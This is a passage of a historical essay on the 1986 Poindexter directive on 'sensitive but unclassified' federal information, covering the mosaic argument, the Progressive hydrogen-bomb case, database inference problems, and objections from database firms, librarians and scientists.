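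Poindexter (1986) issued the final version, *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications*, on 29 October 1986 and ordered all executive departments and agencies to implement it immediately. The policy treated information as sensitive if its disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction could "adversely affect national security or other Federal ...".

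The last four words changed the policy by making a connection to national security optional. NSDD-145 had required officials to make that connection, however loosely. Poindexter's text described the other interests as including, but "not limited to," economic, human, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law enforcement information, the privacy of personal data, and the confidentiality of business information given to the government.

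The "sensitive but unclassified" category closed the gap that Reed had identified, since Social Security records now qualified for protection. But it grouped those records with information that might help a foreign army, under a structure that the Defense Department largely ran.

The standard of harm was also low. Even a Confidential stamp required an official to expect damage to national security, but an official could call a document sensitive if harm to any federal interest seemed possible. Agencies have an interest in avoiding lawsuits, awkward questions and budget cuts. Unlike Reagan's classification order, the definition did not forbid using the label just to spare an agency embarrassment.

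Poindexter left the decision to the head of each department or agency, so critics who imagined NSA going through civilian files and marking them were wrong about who would do it. The director of central intelligence also had a role in identifying information that bore on intelligence sources and methods. NSA's director could advise agencies on what foreign spies were looking for, but was to help with the agencies' systems only "when requested". The July draft lacked that condition, so on this point the final version restrained NSA a little more.

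The policy applied to all executive agencies and their contractors if they handled sensitive information electronically. *NACSI No. 6002*, a 1984 instruction, already required protection for contractors' unclassified communications related to national security, but the new policy reached much further. The July draft had applied to contractors that handled sensitive "Federal Government information", but the final text dropped "Federal Government". Without those words, it was unclear whether the policy also covered a contractor's files unrelated to its federal work, though the definition's repeated references to government interests suggest that it did not.

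The directive also lacked other safeguards. It did not list particular records or require agencies to publish their own lists. The July draft would have made agency heads identify categories of sensitive information, but the final version dropped that requirement. The sensitive label had no expiry date, nobody outside the agency could appeal against it, and the agency did not have to record who had applied it or why. The public had no chance to comment on the policy before it took effect. Classified information had most of these protections against overuse, so in some respects an official needed less justification to label a document sensitive than to classify it.

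### Four documents under the two definitions

To protect an Agriculture Department forecast of the American corn harvest in the week before publication, an official acting under NSDD-145 would have had to argue that a leak could hurt national security, perhaps because Soviet grain buyers could use the forecast in negotiations. That argument would have been weak in most years. The Poindexter directive did not require it, because agricultural information was on the list and a leak would let a few traders profit at everyone else's expense. Protecting the forecast until publication makes good sense, but the directive did not tell the department to remove the label afterward, when the reason for it was gone.

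The 1984 test would almost certainly exclude an abstract of a published drug trial in a database that the National Library of Medicine distributes, unless the drug was something like an antidote to nerve gas. Under the 1986 directive, the abstract could count as "human" or "technological" information, and it would then be covered if disclosure could harm a federal interest. An official who worried about foreign drug companies might decide that it could, even though those companies can read the journal. The Corson panel's test for gray areas had included whether the Soviets could get the same thing elsewhere, but neither directive required officials to consider that.

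A flight safety record is a harder case. Suppose the Federal Aviation Administration has a file on a recurring fault in a type of airliner. Reed thought such information might fall under NSDD-145, presumably because a hostile reader could exploit the fault. The file easily fits the Poindexter definition, for several reasons. If someone altered it, mechanics might miss the fault and passengers might die. If someone disclosed it, the manufacturer might lose sales, or the agency might have to explain why it had not acted. Preventing alteration requires different safeguards from preventing disclosure, but the definition joined the two with "or", so the risk of either was enough to give the file the same label.

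The last document is a physics preprint, a paper that a researcher circulates before a journal publishes it. If the subject is lasers and the Defense Department paid for the work, an official could argue that the preprint meets the 1984 test because it is government-derived and its loss might affect national security. The 1986 definition is even easier to meet, because the preprint is technological information and a university with a federal contract is a contractor.

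But the preprint also reports fundamental research, which NSDD-189 protected, and the Poindexter directive did not mention NSDD-189. The best way to reconcile the two is that the university might have to secure the computer that stored the preprint, but could still send copies to anyone. A committee's policy could hardly repeal an order that the President had signed thirteen months earlier. Still, a cautious contracting officer who had only the newer document might not have known that the earlier order still applied.

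### Securing computers or restricting readers?

Officials maintained that the directives dealt only with the security of systems, while critics read them as permission to withhold unclassified information from the public. Since the Carter administration, officials had used the word "protect" for both securing systems and withholding information, so which reading is correct depends on the rest of the wording.

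The officials had the better case on NSDD-145. Its rule on sensitive government information applied to "systems", and it defined security in terms of interception, unauthorised electronic access and similar technical threats. Paying to search a database is not interception. The main exception was the clause on private information, which required the steering group to protect categories of information and did not mention systems.

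The Poindexter directive is more difficult for them, though some of its language was in their favour. In his foreword, Poindexter wrote that sensitive information "shall have system protection and safeguards", and the operative clauses required agencies to find vulnerable systems and fix them. NTISSC's work was often equally technical. Its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, for instance, gave agencies five years to install automatic access controls on shared computers whose users did not all have permission to see the same classified or sensitive data.

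The changes made since July weaken the officials' case, however. The July draft had defined sensitive information by the harm that could follow from its loss, misuse, destruction or unauthorised alteration "during" its transmission or processing on federal systems. That wording tied the harm to something going wrong while a computer system handled the information. The final version deleted the phrase beginning with "during" and put "disclosure" at the head of the list. Disclosure covers a spy tapping a line, but also a clerk answering a letter or a library lending a report. Whoever made the change may have wanted only a tidier sentence, but information could now count as sensitive because of the harm that could follow from someone simply reading it.

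NSA's own guidance combined advice on computer security with a limit on who could see information. NTISS's *A Guideline on Office Automation Security* (1986), dated five weeks after the directive, advised federal employees on using personal computers. Much of the advice was common sense, such as turning the screen away from the window, collecting printouts and not drinking coffee over the floppy disks. But it also told employees that sensitive unclassified information required no clearance and that "all access is based solely on need-to-know", citing the Privacy Act, which protects personal records. Because the guideline's glossary used Poindexter's definition, a rule that made sense for a colleague's medical file now seemed to apply to crop data and engineering reports as well.

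Ordinary files could also get the label by sharing a disk with sensitive ones. In one of the guideline's examples, a file of standard government salary tables is on a floppy disk with confidential personnel records. Employees had to treat the salary tables as sensitive for as long as they stayed on that disk. They could print the file, check it by hand and treat the printout as ordinary, but the electronic copy kept the sensitive label. The rule was technically sound, because a faulty disk could mix up pieces of different files, but an employee in a hurry would probably have found it easier to leave everything marked sensitive.

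The guideline was advisory, and its need-to-know rule covered employees and office visitors, not members of the public requesting records. The Poindexter directive could not amend the Freedom of Information Act. The critics therefore overstated their case if they meant that the directive created a new legal power to refuse a formal request.

Unlike Poindexter's text, *Advising users on computer systems technology*, federal guidance issued after Congress passed the Computer Security Act, explained that calling information sensitive did not change whether the public could obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act.

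Formal requests also account for only part of what the public learns from the government. Agencies publish reports, lend documents and supply data to companies, and officials often have a good deal of choice about whether to continue. In October 1986 the Poindexter directive instructed these officials to protect any information whose disclosure might hurt a federal interest, without instructing them to weigh the benefits of letting people read it. The directive did not order agencies to withhold anything, but it gave reluctant officials a respectable reason to do so. It involved both computer security and the recent efforts to control unclassified databases, which the Office of Technology Assessment treated as separate but related subjects.

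## Can harmless facts add up to a secret?

Officials who wanted to control unclassified databases relied mainly on the mosaic argument, which holds that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. Reagan gave this as a reason for NSDD-145. Intelligence officers found it easy to believe because they did the same thing to other countries. An analyst might combine a shipyard's job advertisements, a tide table and a newspaper notice about a closed road to work out when a submarine would sail.

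As a case for a middle category, the argument has four steps:

1. Foreign intelligence services collect large amounts of open American data.
2. Computer searches make the pieces cheap to find and assemble.
3. Some of the assembled pictures reveal things that the government may legitimately keep secret.
4. The government should therefore protect the pieces, although none of them qualifies for classification.

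Officials had strong evidence that the Soviets were collecting information, but much less evidence that anyone was assembling secrets from databases. Even if someone was, labelling the individual facts as sensitive might not have stopped it.

### What the Soviets were collecting

The most detailed evidence came from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It described how Soviet weapons designers sent requests for Western documents and equipment to a commission of defence ministers, which passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. According to a newspaper clipping in the CIA's files, the report rested largely on internal Soviet documents, which makes it more credible than an outside estimate. The report said the collectors obtained roughly 100,000 documents a year worldwide, about 90% of them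 unclassified.

NASA was the Soviets' most important source of unclassified aerospace material from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. They obtained papers on the space shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and propulsion, which the Pentagon believed had saved them years of work and millions of roubles on their own very similar shuttle. They also sought reports on the Sidewinder missile, the F-15 and the B-52 from the National Technical Information Service, the Commerce Department's clearinghouse for government research. Electronic databases made such papers easier to find and order.

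In its September 1985 report, the Pentagon asserted that unclassified abstracts "taken in the aggregate" might reveal American strategic capabilities and vulnerabilities, but its pages on databases gave no examples. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) complained that the Pentagon had made its claims about databases "without citing any evidence". The article dated the Pentagon paper to September 1984, but the passages it quoted match the 1985 report almost word for word, so the magazine probably had the same document and got the year wrong. The complaint is fair to the pages on databases but not to the report as a whole, which is full of figures.

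The shuttle papers don't show harmless facts adding up to a secret either. A Soviet engineer who read a NASA study of heat-resistant materials learned its contents without having to combine it with anything else. An official can read a document and tell whether it is too useful to give away.

According to the report, about 76% of the acquired documents and hardware that the Soviets valued most were probably already classified, export-controlled or under some other Western government control. At most about a quarter had been freely available, and the rest had got out despite existing rules. A new label might have kept back some of the freely available material, but it would have done little to stop William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft who passed material to Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981.

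*Controlling Unclassified Scientific and Technical Information* (Blados, 1987), a defense of the Pentagon's controls from inside the Air Force, borrowed heavily from the 1985 report but overstated its evidence. The report said the Soviets sought unclassified documents because their engineers found them valuable. Blados wrote that such documents "contribute most significantly" to the Soviet effort, which the figures do not show.

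The Senate Intelligence Committee added its own warning in *Meeting the Espionage Challenge*, dated 3 October 1986. The report described billions of dollars of actual and potential damage to military programmes, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Charges Spy Damage Total in Billions* (1986), this damage came from recently exposed spies. The committee's argument about open information, quoted in Physics Today's *Making waves*, was that American openness let hostile services "focus their efforts on those few areas" where the country needed confidentiality. That is plausible, since a spy service that gets its easy material from open sources can use its agents for the rest. But the argument applies equally to the telephone book and the *Congressional Record*, and the committee itself thought that democracy and science depended on this openness.

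The committee also worried that large databases and sophisticated searches made it fairly easy to piece together information that deserved to be classified "top secret." *Physics Today* gave a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb as an example.

### The *Progressive* case

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, commissioned Howard Morland to find out how a hydrogen bomb works, in order to show that official secrecy about it served no useful purpose. Morland was a former Air Force pilot who had taken five college courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months, he read recruitment brochures, environmental impact statements, books and articles, toured every weapons plant that would let him in, interviewed scores of scientists and engineers, and guessed at the rest. The magazine's editor described what followed when the article finally appeared (Knoll (1979), in *The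 'secret' revealed*).

The government went to court to stop publication, and on 9 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order. The government's lawyers made an unusually strong version of the mosaic argument, claiming that the government could classify and censor public-domain information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

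Later that month, Warren (1979) granted an injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The article contained concepts that he could not find in public sources. He thought Morland's skill in recognising what was relevant had added something even where the information was public. He compared Morland with the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren did not believe anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that would not work.

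The injunction lasted six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case the next day (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). An appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The government gave up while the case was still in the appeals court, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the magazine could publish. *Physics Today* later wrote, incorrectly, that the editors had argued the case successfully before the Supreme Court.

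Morland's article is decent evidence that an outsider can assemble a secret, because he was an amateur and got close enough to alarm the government. But some of his information may not have been harmless or public. He got one important hint from a student in Alabama, who claimed to have heard it from people at the Oak Ridge weapons plant. Energy Department officials suspected that sympathetic scientists at two national laboratories had helped the writers of the hydrogen bomb stories. Morland denied having had access to classified material. If insiders did help him, they were leaking secrets, which the law already covered.

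The case gives less support to the claim about computers. Morland's list of sources does not include a database, so screening database subscribers would not have slowed him. He needed patience and the judgement to recognise useful facts. A computer search in 1986 could find every abstract containing the word "tritium", but the reader still had to work out which ones mattered.

Supporters of a middle category could draw another lesson from the case. The government had waited until someone put the facts together and then failed to suppress the result, even with the Atomic Energy Act on its side. Perhaps it should have protected the individual facts earlier, though someone would have had to know which ones to protect.

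### Choosing what to label

The Office of Technology Assessment described the new category as covering information that was sensitive "alone or in combination with other unclassified information". An official can judge whether a document is sensitive alone by reading it, but judging whether it is sensitive in combination requires comparing it with everything else that a reader might have.

A database of 1,000 records, each harmless by itself, contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 groups of three. An official who spent one minute checking each pair, working 2,000 hours a year, would finish in a little over four years. Checking the groups of three at the same rate would take almost 1,400 years. One more record would add 1,000 pairs and 499,500 groups of three.

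Neither an official nor a foreign analyst could check them all, but the analyst would not need to. The analyst starts with a question, such as how far a missile can fly, and looks only for facts that bear on it, while the official has to anticipate everybody's questions. This advantage is the best reason to take the mosaic argument seriously.

The official's best response is to work backwards from the secret. The office that runs the missile programme knows that the range is secret, so it can list the facts from which someone could calculate it, such as the fuel load and the weight of the warhead, and withhold one or two of them. This is practical for a modest number of known secrets, but it did not require a new category. Reagan's 1982 classification order already allowed officials to classify information that would cause damage "in the context of other information". An official who could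 identify a dangerous combination could therefore classify a piece of it, as long as the government controlled that piece and had not yet released it.

The "sensitive" label was more useful to officials who could not identify a specific dangerous combination of facts, and they were likely to apply it far too widely. If a database has 1,000 records and one in every million possible groups of three is dangerous, with the dangerous groups scattered at random, there would be about 166 dangerous groups, and about 390 records would belong to at least one. An official who labelled every record that could contribute to a secret would restrict almost 40% of the database. Removing one record from each dangerous group would be enough, and would take out at most 166 records, but only someone who had already identified the groups could choose which records to remove. Even that would fail if a nearby library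 had the same facts on paper.

### Aggregation and inference

Computer scientists had been working on related problems since the 1970s. They used the term "aggregation problem" for cases where a collection was more sensitive than any item in it. The usual example was an intelligence agency's telephone directory, which reveals the agency's size and organisation even though a single number reveals very little.

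In the inference problem, a user deduces something forbidden from answers that the system is allowed to give. Suppose a company's database reports total salaries only for groups of ten or more employees. The Boston office has 30 employees, and only one of them is a female lawyer. A user requests the total for the whole office, then the total for everyone there except female lawyers. The groups have 30 and 29 members, so the database provides both totals. The difference between them is the female lawyer's salary. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz called this technique a "tracker" and showed that a minimum group size was a poor defence against it.

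Researchers tried several other defences. A database could keep a log of each user's questions and refuse one that overlapped too much with earlier ones. It could add small random errors to its totals, or calculate them from a random sample. It could also limit how many records one person retrieved, to guard against aggregation. Designers could restrict the link between facts and leave the facts open, so that anyone could see a list of employees and a list of projects, but few people could see who worked on what.

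These methods all had drawbacks, and they suited a personnel file much better than the published literature. A log is useless if two users split the questions, or if one user asks the second question in a different company's database. Small random errors leave a salary total useful but would make an engineering abstract unreliable. Designers can restrict a link only if they already know that it is the secret.

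Still, the researchers were at least trying to control combinations, which Poindexter's definition did not mention.

### Does the argument stop anywhere?

Critics replied that almost any fact could be a piece of some mosaic, so an official could use the argument to withhold anything. Morland gave an example of such caution from October 1978, when Representative Ronald Dellums asked the Energy Department to explain publicly why it expected a shortage of plutonium. The department replied that the list of questions itself contained secret data and should be classified.

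Legal scholars have mostly accepted the factual claim behind the mosaic argument but objected to how agencies use it. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a description of the world, but notes that people usually use it to argue for something. In a 2005 Yale Law Journal note, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, David Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but objects that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can test. If a requester shows that a record is harmless, the agency can agree but reply that combining it with other records would be dangerous, and that identifying those records would help the enemy.

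The Supreme Court had supplied the defenders' answer in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). It said that something trivial to the uninformed may be "of great moment" to a person with "a broad view of the scene". *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, published by emptywheel, quotes the passage from a later case. This is a good reason to listen to an intelligence officer who has examined a particular record and knows what a rival service already has, but a weaker reason to trust the head of a civilian department, who may lack that broad view and may have other motives for withholding the record.

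Blados offered firmer limits. The Pentagon's rules kept the tests in the 1983 law on export-controlled technical data and also required that the data disclose critical technology. A harvest forecast would clearly fail. These tests set a limit, but they do so by leaving out the mosaic argument. An official applies each test to one document at a time, and a document that discloses critical technology is dangerous whether or not anyone combines it with another.

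The 1985 Pentagon report had suggested a broader control on databases, which was to screen every candidate entry and then either keep sensitive government information out or limit it to American and allied defence contractors. It conceded that this might hold back American research, and critics thought that restricting unclassified information would hurt the United States more than its adversaries. The mosaic argument cannot settle that dispute because it covers only what an enemy might gain from assembling the pieces, and American engineers assemble them too.

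Pozen wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely. An agency might have to explain to a judge, in private if necessary, what the other pieces of information were and what they would reveal together. That would again limit what agencies could withhold, because a general worry would not be enough. He thought the theory was inherently and especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*. Agencies have used the argument more often since the attacks of September 2001, Just Security reported, and outsiders have trouble finding out how they use it. One requester sued the FBI for records about its own use of mosaic reasoning, and in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) the D.C. Circuit found that the bureau had not adequately explained its handling of the request.

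A federal appeals court also used the same reasoning against the government in 2010, when it held that tracking a suspect's car for a month reveals far more than watching any single trip, and that the police therefore needed a warrant. The reasoning is easier to apply in such a case because a judge can count the days of tracking and see everything the police collected. An official deciding whether to release an engineering report has no such record of what its readers already know.

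## Why did database companies, librarians and scientists object?

Officials who wanted to keep foreign readers from piecing together secrets from unclassified information needed help from those who supplied it. By 1986 these suppliers included companies that sold database searches over telephone lines. A customer could find technical data in seconds that might have taken months to find in a library. Dialog, which belonged to Lockheed, offered more than 250 databases to 80,000 customers, many of them overseas. Mead Data Central ran Lexis, a legal database, and Nexis, a news database.

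Soviet scientists legally searched American databases too, through networks in Canada, Europe and elsewhere. *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access Of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986) reports that they had said so publicly.

### The Pentagon's plans for databases

In May 1986 the Defense Department was considering several ways to stop them. It might put sensitive data behind a special password, require foreigners to hold an export licence before they searched, or install software that tracked who searched for what. A search for "defense electronics" and "phased-array radar", for example, might set off the software. Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the committee that wrote policy under NSDD-145, told Schrage that if the answer meant "putting a monitor on Nexis-type systems, then I'm for it", but he wondered how to do this without interfering unnecessarily.

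Stephen Bryen, who had defended the Pentagon's intervention at the San Diego meeting, wanted the government to license access to databases. He admitted that existing law might not allow this and that global computer networks would make any rule hard to enforce.

Roger Summit, Dialog's president, did not know what authority the government would use. Mead's general counsel said the company kept its clients confidential and knew of no government inquiries. Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association, which represented the database companies, accepted that the government had legitimate security concerns but thought it dangerous for officials to censor or restrict the flow of information.

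### Diane Fountaine's speech

Diane Fountaine, who directed information systems in Latham's office, gave the companies more reason to worry. On 11 November 1986, thirteen days after Poindexter issued his directive, she spoke at the association's convention in New York. The White House had neither announced the directive nor published it in the Federal Register, and Physics Today reported that the public first learned of it from her.

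The magazine quoted Fountaine as saying that the question was not whether the government would protect information, but "where will the controls be applied?" The Office of Technology Assessment quoted him differently, from a draft transcript that the association had supplied. In the transcript, the issue was "what information we are going to protect", both inside the federal government and "within industry".

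The magazine's version sounds more threatening because it uses the word "controls", while "protect" could have meant encrypting a telephone line. But the transcript explicitly mentions industry, which supports the companies' belief that the department had plans for them. The two quotations may come from different parts of the speech.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Fountaine apparently meant to reassure her listeners that any restrictions would apply to Soviet users and not to American scientists. But a database company could turn away Soviet users only if it knew who all its users were. A subscriber might be a university library or a trading firm in Vienna, and the company could see which password was used but not who typed it. Jack Simpson, Mead's president, recalled that members of the audience asked how anyone could expect them to "police the systems".

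### The visits to Mead

The Office of Technology Assessment also described visits to the companies by the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, who asked how the companies might place controls on subscribers. Multinational Monitor (1987) mentioned reports of NSA and CIA visits and an approach to Nexis. In Goldberg's *The National Guards* (1987), Mead said that the Air Force, the CIA and the FBI had visited, and that they had asked for subscribers' names and what the company might do if the government imposed restrictions.

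The accounts differ on which agencies took part, perhaps because they cover different visits, but they agree that the government asked about customers. Mead's lawyer knew of no such inquiries in May 1986, so the agents probably visited Mead later that year or early in 1987.

Mead removed all the unclassified technical data that the government had supplied, including the database of the National Technical Information Service, apparently without being ordered to. Goldberg attributes this to government pressure and Mead's wish to avoid a confrontation. His article is hostile to the Pentagon and has at least one error, naming Weinberger as the signer of NSDD-145. If he is right about Mead, though, its nearly 200,000 users, presumably very few of them Soviet, lost access to reports that the government itself was still selling.

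Simpson took the industry's case to Congress in February 1987. He did not object to controls on classified data, but he argued that no "magical transformation" occurred when someone typed an unclassified document into a computer. He also warned that the new policies could bring the industry to a halt. The House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) summarises his testimony.

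Customers paid Mead because a searchable collection is much more useful than the same pages on a shelf. It is also more useful to a spy, even though, as Simpson pointed out, typing a report into a database adds no facts to it. Donald Weadon, a lawyer who specialised in export controls, suggested that software could select and organise public information until the result resembled controlled information. That might justify controls on certain searches, but it is a weaker reason to label each document, since a patient reader could still use a printed index.

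The warning that the industry would collapse is harder to assess. Losing the government's engineering reports would not have ruined a company that mainly sold legal information and news. Screening every customer might have cost much more, but the government never required it.

Latham answered that the definition of sensitive information was "just a guideline, just an advisory" and gave the Defense Department no right to go into private records. This was a fair reading of the Poindexter directive, but it was less convincing as an account of the department's intentions, because Latham had publicly supported monitoring Nexis and agents had since asked Mead for its subscribers' names.

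Banks had a separate complaint about NSA. They protected electronic transfers with NBS's Data Encryption Standard, and NSA had announced that it would not recertify the standard after 1988. A security manager at BankAmerica told Congress that the announcement had already slowed work on protecting transfers. If so, a policy meant to improve system security was hindering it at some of the private companies it was supposed to help.

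### NASA's "No-No list"

Critics of the directive often cited a NASA practice known as the "No-No list". For many years, NASA's information centre had screened everyone who asked for a subscription to *NASA Tech Briefs* or for the supporting technical documents. The agency did not provide either to foreigners or their representatives in the United States.

Officials actually applied "the so-called No-No list", but the Poindexter directive did not create it. A NASA memorandum discussed the list on 30 September 1986, a month before Poindexter issued the directive. The Office of Technology Assessment found that NASA had apparently inferred its authority from export law, and that its motives included economic competition as well as national security. Under a related practice called "early domestic dissemination", NASA gave some data to American companies first, on condition that they did not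 publish it or send it abroad for a certain period.

The list showed what screening by nationality could look like. Screening was easier for NASA than it would have been for Dialog, because NASA was deciding who could receive its own publications and did not need foreign customers. Many of Dialog's customers were overseas, and most of them had presumably done nothing suspicious.

### Librarians and the choice of readers

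The American Library Association told its members about the directive that winter. In *Washington Hotline*, a column for academic librarians, Henderson wrote that it gave agencies authority to restrict the release of a broad range of unclassified information. The directive could not override the Freedom of Information Act, but libraries got most of their government documents because agencies chose to publish them, and a cautious agency could publish less.

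On 28 May 1987 the National Commission on Libraries and Information Science, a federal advisory body, held a hearing on the subject at the Library of Congress. The White House had withdrawn the Poindexter directive ten weeks earlier, but NSDD-145 and its undefined category were still in force. Sandra Peterson of Yale University, speaking for the library association's Government Documents Round Table, testified that the proposed definition was broad enough to cover much of what the government collected and published. The group wanted the public to have access to all unclassified government information, in every format.

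Free Government Information's *Hearing On Sensitive But Not Classified Information (1987)* quotes the hearing's published introduction, which describes the main disagreement. Librarians generally thought the government should classify sensitive material so that librarians would not have to decide which information to keep from foreigners. Officials wanted to slow the flow of technology to the Soviet bloc, but preferred that librarians exercise some judgement. They pointed out that classifying the material would take time and money and would keep it from Americans as well.

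Librarians asked for sensitive reports to be classified because an official who classifies a report knows what is in it, and a classified report stays out of the library. A librarian handling a sensitive but unclassified report on ceramics would have to guess why it was sensitive and whether the person asking for it was a risk, often based only on that person's name or accent.

The officials were right that American readers would have lost a great deal if the government had taken the librarians' advice and classified everything it considered sensitive. But officials were unlikely to do that, because classification was so much trouble. As with university research, a rule that material must be either classified or open would probably have left most of it open.

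Librarians' discretion would probably not have kept much from the Soviets. If one librarian refused a Soviet officer, the officer could try another library or send an American student.

### The FBI's Library Awareness Program

The FBI was already asking some librarians to watch their readers. On 1 October 1987 the library association's Intellectual Freedom Committee warned members about the bureau's "Library Awareness Program". Henderson reported in another *Washington Hotline* that agents had approached several academic libraries over the previous year to warn them about hostile foreign agents and ask for help. The help could include giving the names of foreign students and the subjects of their searches. Documents the FBI later released showed that such contacts dated back to the 1960s and involved at least 21 libraries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its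 Library Probes*.

The FBI's program was separate from the directives, though people often discuss them together. The directives concerned the protection of information, while the FBI was collecting information about readers as part of its counterintelligence work. An agent did not need a "sensitive" label to ask who had been reading a public journal, and the FBI's visits continued after the White House withdrew the Poindexter directive.

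On 20 June 1988, librarians told a House subcommittee that the FBI's program threatened the free flow of information more than Soviet espionage did. The FBI said in written testimony that it had limited the program to scientific and technical libraries in the New York area, and that agents interviewed librarians elsewhere only occasionally, to follow specific leads. Duane Webster of the Association of Research Libraries testified that 18 libraries had reported approaches by the FBI. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) treated his testimony as contradicting the bureau.

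The number alone does not settle the matter, because the FBI had admitted to some interviews outside New York. The librarians' descriptions were more damaging. College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline* reported that librarians gave examples of general inquiries, in New York and elsewhere, about what people with "foreign sounding names" had been reading or searching for.

James Geer, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, appeared on 13 July and said the bureau wanted librarians to notice unusual events, such as an agricultural attaché asking about pulse power, a form of energy used in radar. That request would be suspicious, but the librarian would have to know the reader's job to recognise it. A librarian who didn't know could easily end up reporting any foreigner who asked about physics.

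William Sessions, the FBI's director, made a stronger argument in May, when he said that hostile intelligence services also used libraries to recruit people. The FBI certainly had to investigate that, but it could do so by asking about a particular suspect, and librarians had a procedure for such requests. In 38 states and the District of Columbia, the law protected library users' privacy unless investigators had a court order or subpoena. On the day Geer testified, the library association's council condemned the program and called for its immediate end, but Geer told the subcommittee that the bureau intended to keep seeking information from librarians.

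The FBI also investigated the program's critics. According to an internal memorandum of February 1989, the bureau ran checks on 266 people to find out whether the Soviet Union was behind the campaign against the program. A spokesman called these "minimal checks". They explain librarians' reluctance to rely on the bureau's discretion better than any of its testimony does.

### Physicists, engineers and supercomputers

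Scientists had fought the government over conferences for years, and now they worried about the databases that were replacing printed indexes. The American Institute of Physics ran a database called SPIN, which held abstracts from some 90 physics journals, including translations from Russian. A rule barring Soviet users from SPIN would have denied them summaries of their own colleagues' work. Another service, Physics Briefs, was available through centres in West Germany and Japan, where an American restriction might have had little effect.

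The institute also published Physics Today, so the magazine had an interest in the dispute. It wrote that the directive would have let NSA and the Defense Department review the contents and users of government-sponsored services, even Medline, the National Library of Medicine's database. This overstated the power of NSA and the Defense Department, since agency heads made those decisions. The magazine did not report any restrictions on SPIN or Medline.

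The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was responding to a more definite proposal, which the Air Force was considering in 1986, to move sensitive material from open databases to a special one that only American citizens could use. The plan could have affected private services such as Dialog and *Chemical Abstracts* as well as the government's own. According to Conn's message to an online discussion group, *Export Control and the IEEE* (1986), the IEEE's newspaper reported that the idea came from a general concern about technology transfer and not from specific incidents.

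Benjamin Leon, who chaired the IEEE's technology transfer committee, wrote to the Air Force that May to oppose the plan. He thought it would slow down both military and civilian research in the United States. Engineers in allied countries might find it easier to repeat the work than to apply for access. Soviet bloc countries would discover that all the valuable material was in one place, and would spend whatever they needed to get access to it.

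Leon's last point used the mosaic argument against the Air Force, because the special database would have picked out the important facts for a foreign analyst. Leon was probably too confident that the Soviets would gain access, since stealing a password is harder than buying a subscription. But the Soviets would have had to recruit only one authorised user, and a database useful to American engineers would have needed thousands.

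The Pentagon had gone further in restricting supercomputers. *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985) reported in August 1985 that it planned to keep some foreign students and scholars from using them at American universities. By May 1986, the Pentagon had ruled that Soviet scientists should not use supercomputers in the United States. Bryen reasoned that letting someone use a computer was the same as exporting it, so nobody should use a machine that the government would not let them buy.

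This makes sense for a supercomputer, because a visitor who can run calculations on it gets most of the benefit of owning one. Bryen then applied the same reasoning to databases stored on powerful computers, where it is much weaker, because someone who searches a file of abstracts gets only a list of abstracts and cannot use the machine to simulate a warhead.

The Poindexter directive added to the confusion at universities. The National Science Foundation had set up five academic supercomputer centres, and Pentagon officials insisted that the directive covered the foundation like every other agency. The foundation replied that it had given up ownership of the machines and did not control how people used them. A separate government panel was still studying access to the centres when Poindexter issued the directive, and Physics Today suggested that the policy might take effect before the panel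 finished.

Francis Sobieszczyk, who headed the Pentagon's scientific and technical information section, tried to calm these fears by saying that the policy affected "only our own databases and communications links". That limit would have exempted SPIN, but not the Pentagon's own collections, which some scientists relied on. His statement was also hard to reconcile with the Air Force's plan, which might have included private services.

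### Civil liberties and the First Amendment

Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the government did not need another, vaguely defined category because statutes already protected classified information and trade secrets. He also objected to giving the NSA power over unclassified information, because the agency had no public charter and he thought citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions.

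NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, had told Congress in a February 1986 letter that each department would decide for itself what was sensitive. That answered the complaint about NSA, but citizens still had nobody to appeal to if a department used the label too freely. Latham said that officials had "carefully thought through" the policy with lawyers. He said "sensitive" was not a new level of classification and meant only that the data needed some kind of protection.

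But Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, told Congress that the definition covered all data "that anyone would spend money on". NBS stood to gain authority if NSA lost it, but the wording of the directive supported his reading. Multinational Monitor suspected that the definition's list of economic and industrial interests was meant to keep information from foreign competitors, and complained that American taxpayers would lose access to information they had paid for.

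The First Amendment argument depended on whose information the government was restricting. An agency can decline to publish its own crop report without censoring anyone, although a citizen may be able to get the report under the Freedom of Information Act. Forbidding Mead to sell newspaper articles to a customer, however, would restrict a private publisher, and the customer could still read the same articles in the newspaper. The library association emphasised readers' "First Amendment right to receive information".

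Officials knew this could be a serious obstacle. They told Schrage that they had not settled whether databases had the same constitutional protection as other media, and the State and Commerce Departments were still unsure after Poindexter issued the directive. The government had used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, but it had no comparable statute for news stories or physics abstracts. To test the question in court, however, a company would have needed an order to challenge, and Mead had taken down the government's reports without receiving one.

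## How did Congress end the policy, and what did it leave standing?

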